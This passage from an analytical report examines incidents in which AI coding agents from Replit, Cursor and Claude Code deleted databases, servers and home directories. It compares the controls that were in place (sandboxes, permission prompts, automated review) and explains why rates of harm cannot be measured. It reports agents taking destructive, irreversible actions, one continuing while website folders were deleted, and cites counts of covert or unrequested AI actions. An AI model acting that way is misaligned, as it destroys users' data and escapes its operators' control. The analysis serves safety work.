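A fairer test of a fix is whether the same kind of mishap recurs in the product that received it. The evidence for Replit is thin. In a thread on Replit's forum from around April 2026, titled "Replit-managed Neon DB locked out after agent ran ALTER ROLE", the poster reported that the app had been down for more than ten hours. `ALTER ROLE` changes a database user's settings, such as its password or its right to log in. If the agent changed the account that the live app uses, the app would lose access to data that was still intact.

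Replit's separation of databases should have prevented this, but the app may have been an older one that still had a single database. Alternatively, the two databases may have shared a server. In Postgres, the database software involved, roles belong to the whole server, so a change to a role in development would also affect production. Restoring an earlier copy of the data might not help in either case. The thread had no replies, so nobody confirmed or corrected the user's diagnosis.

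A livelier thread from November 2025 has a title ending in "Database gone" and quotes what appears to be the agent's warning of "concerning news about your existing data". That was a month before Replit made its new database the default for all new apps. A September 2025 thread called "Go back to unified Database" suggests that some users disliked the separation itself. None of this shows that the agent has again deleted live records in a newer app with two databases, which the fix was supposed to prevent, but forum titles are a poor way to find out.

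Cursor's record is worse. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user reports that on 13 May 2026 the agent wiped much of a Windows server that ran live websites. The whole prompt was "sync". The agent ran into a permissions problem with a folder and tried to delete it by passing a command from one Windows shell to another. The two shells handle quotation marks differently, which by the user's analysis cut the path down to the root of the C: drive. The server lost about 250 GB, along with its private keys and part of Cursor itself. The user adds that the agent continued even after the output showed website folders being deleted.

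The report is one-sided but unusually specific, and Cursor's reply didn't dispute it. The employee who replied asked for the exact command and the user's auto-run setting, so it isn't clear whether anyone approved the deletion. The employee advised against running Cursor as administrator on production systems, recommended the allowlist, and said the company was "actively working on improved safety guardrails".

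A Cursor employee had acknowledged the same quoting hazard in the thread *Critical incident*, and other Windows users lost a drive and much of a system folder in 2026. The recurrence is unsurprising because Cursor's spring 2026 fix didn't cover shell commands.

Two incidents may also have tested Claude Code's rule against automatically deleting the home folder. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributed the loss to a "variable collision". This suggests that the command referred to the folder through a variable, which the shell replaces with a path only when the command runs. A rule that checks a command's text for the home folder could miss it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a second loss, in which the agent mistook the home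 folder for a temporary backup. Alternatively, the rule may have come after these incidents, or the users may have approved the commands.

### Which controls were in place

The table compares the better-documented incidents with the main controls. It leaves out the television edit, and its entry for the July case is based on the assumption that the agent ran in Claude Code.

| Control | DataTalks.Club, February | Cursor on a Windows server, May | Migration reset, July | 48,000 files, September |
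|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agent away from production | Available, but the owner declined it | Not used: the agent ran on the production server | Available, but not used | Would not have applied to local files |
| Permission prompts | Switched off | Existed, setting unknown | Existed, but the user had told the agent to run what it needed | Existed, setting unknown |
| Automated review | Did not exist yet | Not yet the default | Optional | On by default on several plans, setting unknown |
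| Sandbox | Existed, off by default | Needed WSL2 | Existed, off by default | Needed WSL2 |
| The harness's checkpoints | On by default, but would not have applied to cloud resources | On by default, but would not have applied to system files | On by default, but would not have applied to a database | On by default, but does not record shell deletions |
| Protection against deletion at the storage provider | Available, but not switched on | Would not have applied | A delay on deleting storage would not have covered emptied tables | Would not have applied |

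Checkpoints were the only control on by default in all four cases, and they covered none of the losses. Most of the controls that could have stopped the two database losses were optional, and the users hadn't chosen them. Some took almost no effort to adopt; Grigorev switched on deletion protection within a day of the loss.

The September case may be the exception, because auto mode had become the default for many Claude Code users a month earlier. If the developer was using it, the reviewing model let the script through. That would be understandable, because the script was supposed to delete an old copy, as the user's request called for, and the danger came from something on the disk that the script's text didn't show. A sandbox might not have helped either, since the files were in the project the agent was working on. Codex's sandbox would at least have protected the committed history,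 because it makes the `.git` folder read-only.

The table lists only mishaps that happened, though, so it is biased toward failures and will rarely show a control working. If deletion protection had stopped an agent at a hundred other companies in February, none of those cases would appear in it.

### Platform fixes and self-connected agents

These cases suggest that fixes hold within one vendor's platform but don't reach agents that users connect to production themselves. The February and July losses fit this hypothesis well. In both, the user connected one company's agent to another company's database and supplied the credentials. Replit's separation of databases couldn't protect these users because it exists only on Replit. Only the owner of an AWS account or Supabase project could have imposed the same arrangement there.

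Cursor and Railway are both exceptions to this pattern. Cursor's agent, harness and settings all come from one vendor, yet deletions on Windows kept recurring. After an agent that a customer had connected deleted PocketOS's database, Railway extended its existing delay on deletions to the API, where it covers every such agent, whoever makes it. Prisma's redesign likewise protects an app whichever agent runs the commands.

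A better predictor is whether the vendor making the fix controls what gets damaged. Replit runs the database, so it can decide what the agent's connection reaches. Railway stores the volume, so it can keep the data for two more days. Cursor doesn't control the user's disk, so it can only restrict its own commands. Without a working sandbox on Windows, it has to recognise dangerous commands from their text. This explanation also covers the September loss, which involved no production system and falls outside the original hypothesis.

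The evidence for this conclusion is modest, since it comes from a handful of incidents, several of which rest on one person's account. Agent makers can still do something about the risk. Anthropic, for instance, could turn its sandbox on by default. But a user who connects an agent to production today depends mainly on protections at the database or hosting company, many of which are off by default.

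Grigorev drew a similar lesson but applied only part of it. He told Rootly that an agent should have no way to reach production, because a capable one will find a way around a blocked command. He gave the new project its own Terraform setup but kept both projects in one AWS account, since separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. Even someone who has lost a production database to an agent may find full isolation too much work, which is a reason for providers to make it easier.

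### Cyera's 188 cases

Larger collections of incidents might offer a better test than a few famous stories. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which the security company Cyera published in May 2026, is one of the most widely repeated. It covers September 2023 to May 2026. Cyera's researchers started with 7,246 public records from GitHub bug reports, incident databases, research papers, news stories and developers' discussions, and kept 344 as verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

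The collection is useful evidence that such harm is varied and not confined to a few careless users, but it is less useful for judging fixes. The 188 cases are 2.6% of the records, but that figure reflects how Cyera filtered its sources, not how often agents do harm. The researchers have also described the 188 as the cases that reached production, which isn't the same as cases with no attacker. Anyone who quotes the number should check which meaning applies.

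Cyera also has a commercial reason to count borderline cases. It sells a product called Agent Guardian, and *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series Cyera wrote around that product's summer launch. The company gains if "agent-inflicted damage" becomes a recognised category of risk with its own budget. This doesn't make the cases false, and many come from public sources that others can check.

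Surveys have a similar weakness. Token Security, another security vendor, commissioned a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, The Paypers reports. Among organisations that had experienced an incident with an agent, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disruption and 35% financial loss. These figures show how bad the incidents were but not how likely an incident is. The survey's best-known finding is that 82% of the organisations had agents they didn't know about, which suggests that many couldn't count their own agents.

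### Why nobody can compute a rate of harm

Comparing the rate of harm before and after a fix requires the number of harmful sessions and the total number of sessions. The public record contains neither. It contains only reports, and their number depends on how much people use agents, how often a session does harm, and how often somebody publicizes the harm.

Suppose users run a million sessions a month, one in 10,000 does serious harm, and 5% of the victims post about it. That gives 100 harmful sessions and 5 reports. The vendor then ships a fix that halves the rate of harm, while use of the product grows fourfold. There are now 200 harmful sessions and 10 reports, so the fix seems to have failed even though each session is half as likely to do harm. If growing press interest also means that 10% of cases become public, there are 20 reports. The later incidents in this section are therefore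 not evidence that agents became more dangerous during 2026, just as a year with few reports would not show that the fixes had worked.

Reporting is uneven as well as incomplete. News sites in at least three languages covered the September loss based on one Reddit post, while the report of the locked-out Replit app drew no replies. A striking apology from the agent or a famous model's name helps a story spread. Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases in about six months in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Cyera found fewer incidents in almost three years because it was counting something different.

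Protections leave less public evidence when they work well. When a customer restores a Railway volume from the emailed link, the result is at most a short support thread. When a sandbox blocks a deletion, the agent receives an error and tries something else, and the user may never learn that a folder was at risk.

Vendors could fill much of this gap, because they can count sessions. Anthropic came close when it compared flagged sessions with and without auto mode, but it didn't report how many sessions its monitoring had flagged in each mode. Railway could publish how many volumes customers delete through its API and what share they restore within 48 hours. The old API would have permanently deleted each of those restored volumes. Replit could publish how many migrations users cancel after a warning about lost data. These figures would still miss damage that nobody noticed.
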